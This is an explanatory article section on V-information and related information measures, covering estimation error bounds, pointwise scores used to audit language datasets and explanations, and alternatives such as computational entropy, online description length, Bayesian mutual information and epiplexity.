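A larger family may have less V-information than a smaller one, because it may predict better without the message. The Gaussian example showed this for predictors that could not forecast the target's overall probabilities. Enlarging the family can't lower V-information for ordinary classifiers with an intercept and no other information. Their V-entropy without a message is already H(Y), so a larger family can only reduce the loss with the message. V-information can still fall if these classifiers have some information, such as the text of a problem, before the message arrives.

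Suppose three students receive two random binary digits and must say whether the digits differ. The first must give the same forecast for every pair. The second can weight the digits and add them, like logistic regression. The third can also multiply them. Each student represents a family that includes all the previous student's forecasts. They then receive a hint, the product of the two digits.

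| Student | Lowest loss without the hint | Lowest loss with the hint | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Weak student | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Strong student | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The hint is worthless to the guesser, who cannot use it. Wu makes the same point about any family that contains only constant predictors. The weak student can use the hint but cannot compute it, so the hint provides a full bit. The strong student can already solve the problem and gains nothing. The value of the hint therefore rises and then falls as ability increases.

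The weak student's gain also exceeds the mutual information, even though logistic regression has an intercept. The digits determine the hint, so the hint gives no Shannon information to someone who has the digits. In the conditional case, V-information is guaranteed not to exceed mutual information only if V can make the best possible forecast from what the decoder already has. The weak student can't do that with the digits alone. Worked solutions can help people for the same reason, even when every step follows from the question.

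The difference between what a stronger and a weaker decoder gain from a message can therefore be negative. In the example, the strong student's gain minus the weak student's is −1 bit. In general, let U be the stronger family and V the weaker family it contains. If both already have X and receive a message Z, the definitions give

I<sub>U</sub>(Z→Y|X) − I<sub>V</sub>(Z→Y|X) = [H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X,Z) − H<sub>U</sub>(Y|X,Z)] − [H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) − H<sub>U</sub>(Y|X)]

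The first bracket is the stronger family's advantage with the message, and the second is its advantage without it. Neither can be negative, because a larger family never has higher V-entropy. The difference is negative whenever the message reduces the stronger family's advantage. Anwar and colleagues measured negative differences between language models, where the weaker model gained more from a text because it had done worse without it.

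The gap can be negative even when the weaker decoder reads the message no better than the stronger one. With the hint, both students can predict the answer equally well, and the gap is negative only because the weak student predicted worse without it. The gap can also be zero when two decoders differ in how well they can use a message. The guesser and the strong student both gain nothing from the hint, although only the strong student could have used it.

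## How is it estimated, for a dataset and for a single example?

V-entropies are averages under the true probabilities of messages and targets, which investigators rarely know. They usually have only a sample of N pairs, each with a message x<sub>i</sub> and a target y<sub>i</sub>. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate V-information by replacing each expected loss with the average loss in the sample:

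Î<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> (1/N) Σ −log f(y<sub>i</sub>|∅) − inf<sub>f∈V</sub> (1/N) Σ −log f(y<sub>i</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>)

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

When the family V is flexible, the estimate can be too high because a predictor in V can fit coincidences in the sample. Suppose each message is a unique serial number and the target is an unrelated coin toss. If V contains every possible lookup table, one of them matches each number in the sample to its result. The estimate is then about 1 bit, although the true V-information is zero.

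Xu and colleagues proved a limit on this error using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit noise. Give each example in the sample a random sign σ<sub>i</sub>, either +1 or −1, and look for the member of V whose log-probabilities best match the signs. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

R<sub>N</sub> = E[sup<sub>f∈V</sub> |(1/N) Σ σ<sub>i</sub> log f(y<sub>i</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>)|]

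Here sup, the supremum, is the counterpart of the infimum for a maximum. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then for any δ below 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) − Î<sub>V</sub>(X→Y)| ≤ 4R<sub>N</sub> + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The complexity term allows for chance patterns in the sample that the family can fit. The other term allows for an unrepresentative sample, and it shrinks with N because replacing one example changes an average loss by at most 2B/N. The error in each of the two entropy estimates exceeds half the bound with probability at most δ, so the chance that either does is at most 2δ. The complexity term typically falls in proportion to 1/√N, in which case quadrupling the sample size halves the bound.

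Xu and colleagues worked out the bound for predictors that forecast a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a mean that is a linear function of the message, with limited weights. If messages have length at most k<sub>x</sub> and targets at most k<sub>y</sub>, their bound in nats is

M/√(4N) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), where M = (k<sub>x</sub> + k<sub>y</sub>)² + ln 2π

For lengths of at most 1, M is 4 + 1.84 = 5.84. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (5.84/200) × 10.79, or about 0.32 nats, and it holds with probability at least 90%. The published formula may give a bound that is slightly too small. Substituting the limits from its proof into the general theorem changes the 1 inside the brackets to 4 and raises the bound to 0.40 nats.

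Both figures are weak guarantees. V-information in this family is half the variance that the message explains, and a target of length at most 1 has a variance of at most 1, so the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats. An estimate of 0.2 nats would therefore be compatible with every possible value. Reducing the bound from 0.32 to 0.01 nats would take about 10 million examples. The actual error may be far smaller, because the bound must hold for every distribution of the data. The theorem also requires log loss to have an upper limit, and it has none for an ordinary classifier that can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

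### Why mutual information is harder to estimate

Mutual information is the V-information of the family of all predictors. That family includes every lookup table, so this bound is useless for estimating mutual information. Estimators of mutual information need other assumptions and have well-known faults. Nearest-neighbour methods infer probabilities from the distances between sample points, which become unreliable when each point has many dimensions. Contrastive methods train a network to pick out a message's true partner from a batch of candidates. Their estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 128 limits it to 7 bits even if the true value is 100 bits. Xu and colleagues also note that the variance of NWJ, a neural estimator, grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

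*When Does Text Inform?* compares six estimators on an artificial time series with 1,279 annotated points. The annotations were correct, incorrect or irrelevant by design, so the researchers knew which text should help a forecaster most. All six estimators ranked the correct text highest. On seven real datasets where the text added little, a nearest-neighbour estimator gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. One neural estimator gave values close to zero, and a contrastive one gave inflated values. V-information, measured as the improvement in R² from adding text to a linear regression, remained stable.

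The estimates are stable partly because the target is easier. A linear regression only has to capture linear patterns, and any other information in the text counts as zero. The study also recommends comparing an estimate with the same estimator's result on shuffled text, because much of the bias then cancels. When the researchers compared correctly dated text with text from other dates in the same real dataset, most estimates showed no significant difference, so the text was informative about the general topic but rarely about the particular date.

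Xu and colleagues tested whether V-information could recover the structure of artificial data in which each variable depended directly on one other, forming a tree. A standard algorithm finds such a tree by linking the pairs with the most mutual information. They replaced mutual information with V-information and gave each link a direction. The trees had between 7 and 20 variables, each with ten dimensions. In one simulation, their method needed only about 100 samples to recover the correct tree using a Gaussian family. In the two experiments they highlight, it made fewer errors than three neural estimators of mutual information at every sample size, although its families did not match the distributions that produced the data.

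The video experiment described earlier used the same method. When the digits moved partly at random instead of by fixed rules, the method recovered the order of all 20 frames. With fixed rules, even a perfect estimate of mutual information could not have ordered the frames, because the mutual information was the same for every pair.

### Training two models

For neural networks, Ethayarajh and colleagues turned the definition into a short recipe:

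1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict the training labels from their inputs.
3. Fine-tune another copy with every input replaced by an empty string, so that it can learn only how common each label is.
4. Calculate the average log loss of both models on the held-out examples, and subtract the loss with the input from the loss without it.

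Using held-out examples prevents the lookup-table error, because memorised answers don't help with new examples. But training may not find the best model in the family. The estimate is too low if the model given the input isn't the best in the family, and too high if the model without the input isn't. The model without the input only has to learn label frequencies, which is easy, so the estimate is more likely to be too low. It may be slightly negative, though true V-information can't be. *Data Checklist* allows for such errors by counting information as usable only if the estimate exceeds 0.01 bits.

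The estimate applies only to the decoder family that the investigator trained. Xu and colleagues examined representations of personal data trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of neural network. On three datasets, other types of network usually extracted more about the attribute than the type used in training. A low estimate for one family is therefore poor evidence that the information is hidden from others.

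### Scoring a single example

Ethayarajh and colleagues defined pointwise V-information (PVI) to measure how much usable information a single example contains. Let g be the best member of V without the input and g′ the best member with it. For an input x with the correct label y,

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g(y|∅) + log₂ g′(y|x)

PVI is the number of bits by which the input reduces the log loss on an example. Suppose a task has three equally common labels, so that g gives the correct one a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives it 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9 ÷ 1/3) = log₂ 2.7 = 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.1, the PVI is log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 bits, which is negative because the forecast was better without the input.

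The estimate of V-information is the average PVI over the held-out examples. If the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on nine examples and 0.1 on a tenth, the average is 1.12 bits. PVI can't exceed log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in this task, but it has no lower limit, so a few confident mistakes can cancel the gains from many correct predictions.

PVI can be negative even when the model chooses the right label. Suppose 70% of the sentences in a dataset are grammatical. If g′ gives a grammatical sentence a 60% chance of being grammatical, it chooses the right label, but the PVI is log₂(0.6/0.7) = −0.22 bits.

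PVI also depends on the distribution the example comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "That was great!" could appear in a restaurant review or a film review, and would probably have a different PVI in each. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset is not the subset's own V-information. If every example in a subset has the same label, the subset's V-information is zero because there is nothing to predict, but the average PVI can still show how easy those examples are for a model trained on the whole dataset.

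### What PVI showed about language datasets

In 2022, Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to study how difficult standard language datasets were for models that are small by current standards. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI has the same task with texts from more genres. In CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT extracted the most information from SNLI, less from MultiNLI and the least from CoLA. Among four models on SNLI, those that extracted more information were also more accurate.

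BERT's correct predictions had a higher average PVI than its wrong ones, by 3.03 bits in SNLI, 2.87 in MultiNLI and 2.45 in CoLA. In all three datasets, predictions began to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits. This agreement is partly due to arithmetic, because with three equally common labels, a prediction must be right if its PVI is above log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits and wrong if its PVI is below zero.

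Some examples with very low PVI had the wrong label. One SNLI example, with a PVI of −7.9 bits, was labeled entailment even though the premise describes a woman laughing and the hypothesis says she is not laughing. In CoLA, "Cynthia chewed" had a PVI of −3.5 bits because it was labeled "ungrammatical", although the sentence is arguably grammatical. A low PVI can result from either a wrong label or a hard example, so someone has to read the examples to tell which it is.

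The researchers also removed parts of the SNLI inputs to find out which parts were useful. The table shows BERT's average PVI in bits for each label.

| Label | Both sentences | Both, with the words shuffled | Only the hypothesis | Only the premise | Only words found in both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Neutral | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
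| Contradiction | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI examples removed less than a tenth of the information, although word order can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The hypothesis alone provided about half of the information, even though the labels describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. A model could therefore do well on SNLI without much of the reasoning the dataset was meant to test.

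In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, BERT could extract 0.724 bits about the label. When all words except 50 potentially offensive ones were deleted, it could still extract 0.490 bits, or 68% of the total. These words added 0.482 bits even for a model that already had each tweet's general sentiment, so they conveyed more than a negative tone. A classifier that relies on such words may miss hate speech that avoids them. In a similar test with a different model, *Data Checklist* found that a set of offensive words provided 0.563 of 0.649 bits, or 87%.

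*Data Checklist* organises such comparisons into ten tests, including tests of whether a feature is informative by itself and whether the rest of the input adds anything to it. It also extends PVI to tasks whose answer is a passage of text, by averaging the log-probabilities of the words or word fragments in the answer. The researchers applied the tests to datasets of human preferences between two responses, which developers use to train language models. The difference in the responses' lengths was often informative about which one people preferred, so a model trained on these data could learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

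### Recent uses in choosing and auditing data

PVI can also rank examples for training. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) proposes using it to reduce large training sets, on the grounds that it measures difficulty for a particular model and allows comparisons between datasets with different labels.

More recent evidence suggests that difficulty is a poor guide to choosing data for large language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested PVI and four other difficulty scores on three question-answering datasets. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the hardest 1% to 75% of the examples. Random selection was consistently competitive and often did best. The hardest examples tended to resemble one another, so they covered less of the task. Accuracy was lower when a subset's mix of examples differed more from that of the full dataset,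 with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

Pandia and colleagues then grouped similar examples and chose one from each group. This did about as well as random selection on the three original datasets, which random selection already covers evenly. It did better than every other method on small subsets of a much more varied collection of training data. The experiment is not a clean test of PVI, because the researchers scored the same examples they had used to train the two models. But scoring held-out examples would not fix the coverage problem, since PVI rates each example separately, regardless of whether it duplicates another chosen example.

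Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, used PVI to study decisions by volunteer moderators on Reddit. The data covered 4.3 million actions in 24 communities over five years. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment. The researchers compared disputed and undisputed cases in a balanced sample of 24,000, treating the last decision as correct. The text of disputed cases contained less usable information about the decision.

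PVI supports the claim that disputed cases are harder for the chosen model to predict from the text it receives. This is narrower than Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that disputed cases are inherently harder. A moderator may consider a user's history or the surrounding conversation, which the comment's text may not reveal. In a disputed case, the last decision may also depend on which moderator acted last, which no reader could predict from the comment.

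### Scoring written explanations

Conditional V-information can measure whether an explanation adds anything to the question and answer it is meant to explain. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with an empty one that only restates the question and answer as a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the empty explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A useful explanation might add that cold slows decay.

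Let b be the empty explanation, r the real one and y the answer. After fine-tuning one model to predict the answer from b and another to predict it from r and b together, the researchers calculated

REV = −log g′(y|b) + log g(y|r,b)

A positive score means the explanation supports the answer with new information. A score of zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

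Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on one dataset of common-sense questions but 0.24 on another, whose explanations were known to be of lower quality. Explanations from a language model scored 0.41 on the second dataset. For 80% of a separate set of 250 GPT-3 explanations, the sign of the score matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer.

REV does not measure whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues used REV to score the reasoning that two language models wrote before answering common-sense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but the average scores for their reasoning were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99. Both models generally wrote reasoning that supported the answers they gave, including the wrong ones.

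The method has a more basic weakness, which *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct. The empty explanation already includes the answer, so if the model can extract it, almost no uncertainty remains and even an excellent explanation scores close to zero. An explanation that states the answer more plainly than the empty one can score higher than one that gives reasons. Conditioning only on the question doesn't help, because an explanation that only states the answer then gets a very high score.

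RORA instead trains a model to ignore the parts of an explanation that give away the answer. This takes three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words that most influence its predictions are probably leaks, since a small model can learn little else.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, producing versions of the explanation that point to different answers but otherwise stay much the same.
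3. The final model trains on all the versions, with a penalty unless the same way of predicting works best on each of them. Words that change with the supposed answer are then useless to it, so it must rely on the rest.

The score is the reduction in log loss compared with a model that has only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts were that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

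| Explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV scored the bare answer highest and the facts lowest. RORA scored the facts about the same with or without the answer, and scored explanations that contained no facts much lower. For explanations written by language models, RORA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. That correlation is still modest, and RORA does not check whether an explanation is true.

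### Prompting instead of training

Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers may want to freeze most of its parameters. But a partly frozen network may be unable to ignore its input, in which case it is not a valid predictive family. It may also be unable to learn the label frequencies from an empty string, which would make the input look more useful than it is.

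Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, estimated PVI without training. They gave a language model one prompt with a few solved examples and the new input, and another with the same labels but empty inputs. In-context PVI is the log-probability the model gives the correct label after the first prompt, minus the log-probability it gives that label after the second.

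The results depended on the prompt and the model. Scores from different sets of solved examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3. People tend to disagree more about hard examples, so the examples on which they agree more should have higher scores. For most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, those examples had lower scores. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI but worse on SNLI.

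The published averages also suggest that prompting with empty inputs is a poor substitute for a trained model. On SNLI, GPT-3's correct predictions had an average in-context PVI of 2.51 bits. SNLI has three labels that are about equally common, so PVI could be at most about 1.58 bits if the model given empty inputs predicted each label at its actual frequency. With empty inputs, GPT-3 must often have given the correct label far less than a 1/3 chance, and some of the score reflects this poor prediction instead of information in the input. On CoLA, the 72% of predictions that were correct averaged 1.16 bits and the rest averaged −7.68 bits. These figures imply an overall average of about −1.3 bits, although true V-information can't be negative.

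In-context PVI may still be useful for ranking examples by difficulty, which is how Lu and colleagues recommend interpreting it. When they used the hardest training examples as the solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on MultiNLI and SNLI but fell by 3 on CoLA, where some of the hardest examples seemed to be mislabeled. The size of a score is less reliable than its rank, especially when comparing models, because a model may appear to extract less information only because it responded badly to the prompt.

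### Overfitting and small samples

Log loss is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI, their V-information estimates had fallen to their lowest by the tenth pass through the training data, while accuracy on new examples had declined only slightly.

The earlier example with three labels shows how this can happen. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in nine cases and 0.1 in the tenth has an estimate of 1.12 bits. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.001, the model still gets nine out of ten right, but the estimate falls to 0.58 bits because of the confident mistake. The V-information of the family has not changed. Investigators can avoid much of this error by stopping training when the loss on a separate validation set is lowest.

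If there are too few training examples, the model may never come close to the best member of its family. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked for this by training BERT on increasing fractions of SNLI. The estimate stopped rising at about 80% of the data, which suggests that the full training set was large enough. If an estimate is still rising when all the data have been used, the true V-information is probably higher.

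A shortage of data can also distort comparisons between decoders, because a large family usually needs more examples than a small one to find its best member. The large family may therefore have more V-information than the small one but a lower estimate. The definition of V-information doesn't account for how many examples a decoder needs, though some other measures do.

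## What other measures of information allow for the observer's limits?

V-information does not account for how many examples a decoder needs or how much an observer loses by making a mistake. Other measures account for these and related limits, and some predate V-information by decades.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a harbour master decides each evening whether to order tugs for the next day. A convoy that sails without tugs costs 10, and tugs that nobody needs cost 1. Without the harbour report, the best policy is to order tugs every day, at an average cost of 0.75. With the report, the harbour master can order them only after a busy evening, which reduces the average cost to 0.25. If both mistakes cost 1, the best policy without the report is never to order tugs, and the report can't reduce the average cost below the 0.25 this policy already achieves. The report has 0.311 bits of mutual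 information with the sailing in both cases, but it reduces the harbour master's average cost by 0.5 in the first case and by nothing in the second.

Loss-based entropy measures uncertainty by these costs. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define it as the lowest expected loss that any available act can achieve:

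H<sub>L</sub>(Y) = inf<sub>a</sub> E[L(Y, a)]

Here L(y, a) is the loss from act a when the target is y. If the acts are probability forecasts and L is log loss, H<sub>L</sub> is Shannon entropy. The information in a message is the average amount by which it reduces H<sub>L</sub>. The statistician Morris DeGroot had proposed a similar measure in 1962, in which any concave function of the probabilities could represent uncertainty. Concavity guarantees that a message never increases uncertainty on average.

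The choice of loss also determines which situation is the most uncertain. Suppose the harbour master knows only that the chance of a sailing is between 10% and 40%. Shannon entropy is highest at 40%, and a forecast of 40% also has the smallest worst-case log loss, 0.971 bits. With the original tug costs, the loss-based entropy is highest at 10%. The best act there is to order tugs, which also has the smallest worst-case cost, 0.9. Grünwald and Dawid proved that, for a wide range of losses, the best act where entropy is highest also has the smallest worst-case loss.

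Loss-based entropy places no limit on how a decision-maker turns a message into an act, so an encrypted report is worth as much as a plain one, whatever the stakes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one message reduces uncertainty at least as much as another, under every concave measure of uncertainty, exactly when adding randomness to the first can produce the second. Encryption with fresh random digits turns the report into the ciphertext, and decryption turns it back, so neither is worth more than the other.

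V-entropy is still a lowest expected loss, but it restricts the rules that turn messages into forecasts. Xu and colleagues point out that this restriction also makes V-information easier to estimate, since a loss-based measure that allows every rule is as hard to estimate from high-dimensional data as mutual information. A generalised V-information combines the two ideas by restricting the rules and allowing any utility in place of log loss.

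### What a feasible test can detect

Cryptographers limit the observer's computing time. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but no feasible test can tell it from a million fair coin tosses.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby (1999) defined a computational entropy for this case, often called HILL entropy after their initials. A source X has computational entropy of at least k bits if there is another source Z, with true entropy of at least k bits, such that

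|P(D(X) = 1) − P(D(Z) = 1)| ≤ ε

for every feasible test D. A test outputs 0 or 1, and ε is a negligibly small number. For the generator, Z can be the million coin tosses, so its output has a computational entropy of a million bits. A test without limits could try every seed. It would recognise all of the generator's outputs, and would mistake coin tosses for one of them with a probability of at most 2<sup>−999,872</sup>.

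Andrew Yao's version of computational entropy measures how far a feasible program can compress a source so that another feasible program can restore it. Yao (1982) also showed that a string passes every polynomial-time test exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance.

For feasible forecasters, the V-entropy of the generator's output is close to a million bits, nearly the same as its computational entropy. A forecaster saves 20 bits on a string of n bits if it gives the string a probability of at least 2<sup>−(n−20)</sup>. Because probabilities add up to 1, it can do this for at most 2<sup>n−20</sup> strings, or about one in a million. Since the generator is secure, no feasible forecaster can save 20 bits on even 1% of its outputs, because a cryptographer could use such a forecaster to tell the outputs from random strings.

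The two measures disagree when an observer can recognise an answer but can't find it. Suppose f is a one-way permutation and the observer knows f(X). A test can apply f to any proposed value of X and check whether the result matches f(X), so it can distinguish X from any other source. The computational entropy of X given f(X) is therefore close to zero, yet the observer can't predict X. Finzi and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time forecaster has a higher total loss when it predicts f(X) and then X than when it predicts them in the opposite order, and that the difference grows faster than the logarithm of the length of X.

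Computational entropy also gives a guarantee beyond prediction. If a source passes every feasible test, any feasible program can use it in place of true randomness. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices. If it ran noticeably slower with a pseudorandom generator's digits than with truly random ones, its running time would be a feasible test that distinguished the two.

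### How much data learning takes

Suppose each message is a string of eight random binary digits, so there are 256 possible strings. In one task, the label is the third digit. In another, each string has an arbitrary label, with half labelled 0 and half labelled 1. If V contains every lookup table, the V-information is 1 bit in both tasks, although the first is much easier to learn.

Online description length includes the cost of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe it through two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the messages, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree on a model and a way of training it, then proceed as follows:

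1. Alice sends the first block of labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely.
2. Alice and Bob each train the model on the labels sent so far, so they have identical models.
3. Alice uses the model's forecasts to compress the next block. Each label costs as many bits as the model's log loss on it.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until Bob has every label.

If the first block contains t₁ labels, the total length is

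L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ<sub>j>t₁</sub> log₂ p<sub>j</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>|x<sub>j</sub>)

where p<sub>j</sub> is the model trained on all the blocks before the one that contains example j. Labels are expensive while the model is still poor, so a pattern that a few examples reveal gives a short code.

For the two tasks above, suppose there are 1,000 examples and Alice sends one label at a time. Their learner initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the eight rules that copy a single digit, divided equally, and 1/2 to lookup tables. The third-digit rule therefore starts with a probability of 1/16, so Alice needs at most 4 bits to send all the labels when they follow that rule. With the arbitrary labels, she needs about one bit whenever a new string appears, or about 250 bits in total.

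Voita and Titov found a similar contrast in ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers. They proposed the measure as part of a debate over what small models trained on such representations can reveal. They trained a small neural network to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag drawn at random for that word. Using ELMo's first layer, which ignores context, the network correctly predicted 93.7% of the parts of speech and 96.3% of the random tags. The online code was 173,000 bits long for the parts of speech and 302,000 bits long for the random tags. Random tags allow higher accuracy because they depend only on the word, while its part of speech may also depend on the sentence. But their code is longer because the network has to memorise them word by word. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten versions of the network, but the code for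 parts of speech was shorter in all ten.

Online description length also grows without limit as examples accumulate, so two lengths are comparable only if they cover the same number of labels. Dividing by that number gives the average code length per label. If training eventually finds the best member of V, this average approaches the conditional V-entropy, and the extra code length per label from learning shrinks to zero. Voita and Titov estimate the total extra length separately by subtracting the loss of the fully trained model from the online code length.

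### What an observer gains after a given amount of data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that V-information does not depend on the data an observer has seen. An observer with ten examples and one with ten million get the same value if they use the same predictive family. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, depends on both the observer's initial beliefs and the data it has seen.

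The observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each forecaster in a set. After seeing a dataset d, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and averages the forecasts accordingly. If q is the resulting forecast, the Bayesian mutual information is

I<sub>B</sub>(X→Y|d) = E[−log₂ q(Y|d)] − E[−log₂ q(Y|X,d)]

The average E uses the true probabilities, as in V-information. But each term uses the forecast the observer would make after seeing d, whereas V-information uses the best forecast in the family.

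Suppose a forecaster at the harbour starts with no opinion and estimates the chance of a sailing from the numbers of sailings and days in port, after adding one to each. It makes one estimate for all evenings together and separate estimates for busy and quiet evenings. The table assumes that the evenings the forecaster sees match the true proportions.

| Evenings seen | Loss without the report | Loss with the report | Bayesian mutual information |
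|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.835 bits | 0.708 bits | 0.127 bits |
| 400 | 0.811 bits | 0.504 bits | 0.308 bits |

The values approach 0.311 bits, which is both the V-information and the mutual information here. Pimentel and Cotterell proved the general result. Let V contain every forecaster to which the prior gives a positive probability. Under certain conditions on the prior and the forecasters,

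I<sub>B</sub>(X→Y|d) → I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y)

as the number of examples in d grows without limit. If V also contains the true probabilities, both quantities equal Shannon's mutual information in the limit.

Before that limit, the information in a message can be negative. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins independently, and an observer who has seen no data believes they will match with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, the observer gives heads on the second a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. After seeing it, the average loss is 1.085 bits, so the information is −0.085 bits. V-information can't capture this harm, because optional ignorance lets the best decoder disregard the first coin.

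Real representations can mislead in the same way. Pimentel and Cotterell trained neural networks to label grammatical relations between English words. When the networks had little training data, BERT and two similar models gave negative information, because their representations contain so many numbers that the networks overfitted. FastText, a simpler representation, gave positive information from the same small samples.

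Processing can also create Bayesian mutual information by supplying a fact the observer lacks. In one proof, the target depends on how far a measurement lies from its true average, and the observer doesn't know that average. Subtracting it from the measurement takes almost no computation, but the observer then doesn't need to learn it.

In practice, this measure differs from V-information partly in how the result is interpreted. The researchers could not average over every possible neural network, so they trained one network on each sample with a penalty for large weights. This closely resembles the method described earlier for estimating V-information. If the training set is small, an investigator estimating V-information would treat the result as an underestimate, while one measuring what a learner gains from that training set would treat it as the answer.

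### What structure an observer can learn

V-entropy measures how unpredictable data remain to an observer. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to measure the structure that the observer has to learn to make its predictions. Consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset X, and draw samples from those probabilities, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

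|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are then

S<sub>T</sub>(X) = |P*|

H<sub>T</sub>(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)]

A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every outcome the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also proved that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but the epiplexity they estimated for natural data grows much faster than this lower bound.

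No one can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method subtracts the final model's loss from the online code length, as Voita and Titov did. This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. A second method encodes a training run in which a student network learns from a teacher's synthetic data, and counts the KL divergence between their predictions at each step. It is more rigorous but 2 to 10 times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Suhas Kotha (2026) notes in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* that the simpler method relies on many heuristics.

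One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and its two neighbours' values. Language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The first row determines the last, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for every rule.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
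|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly to its lowest level | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

V-information would place rule 54 between the other two because its result is partly predictable. It would not show that rule 54 gives a model the most to learn.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little compute learned increasingly complex shortcuts, such as how moving patterns collide. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short rule itself. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the data and the time limit.

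Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, which follows from the moves by simple rules. The other put the board first, so the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. With enough compute, the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model, despite its higher training loss, was more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

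The researchers also found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random. This fits the observation that models trained on text transfer to other tasks more readily than models trained on images, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. A training method that favours data on which the loss is falling fastest selected data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and it produced better models. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, because the estimate measures a sustained fall in loss. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it.

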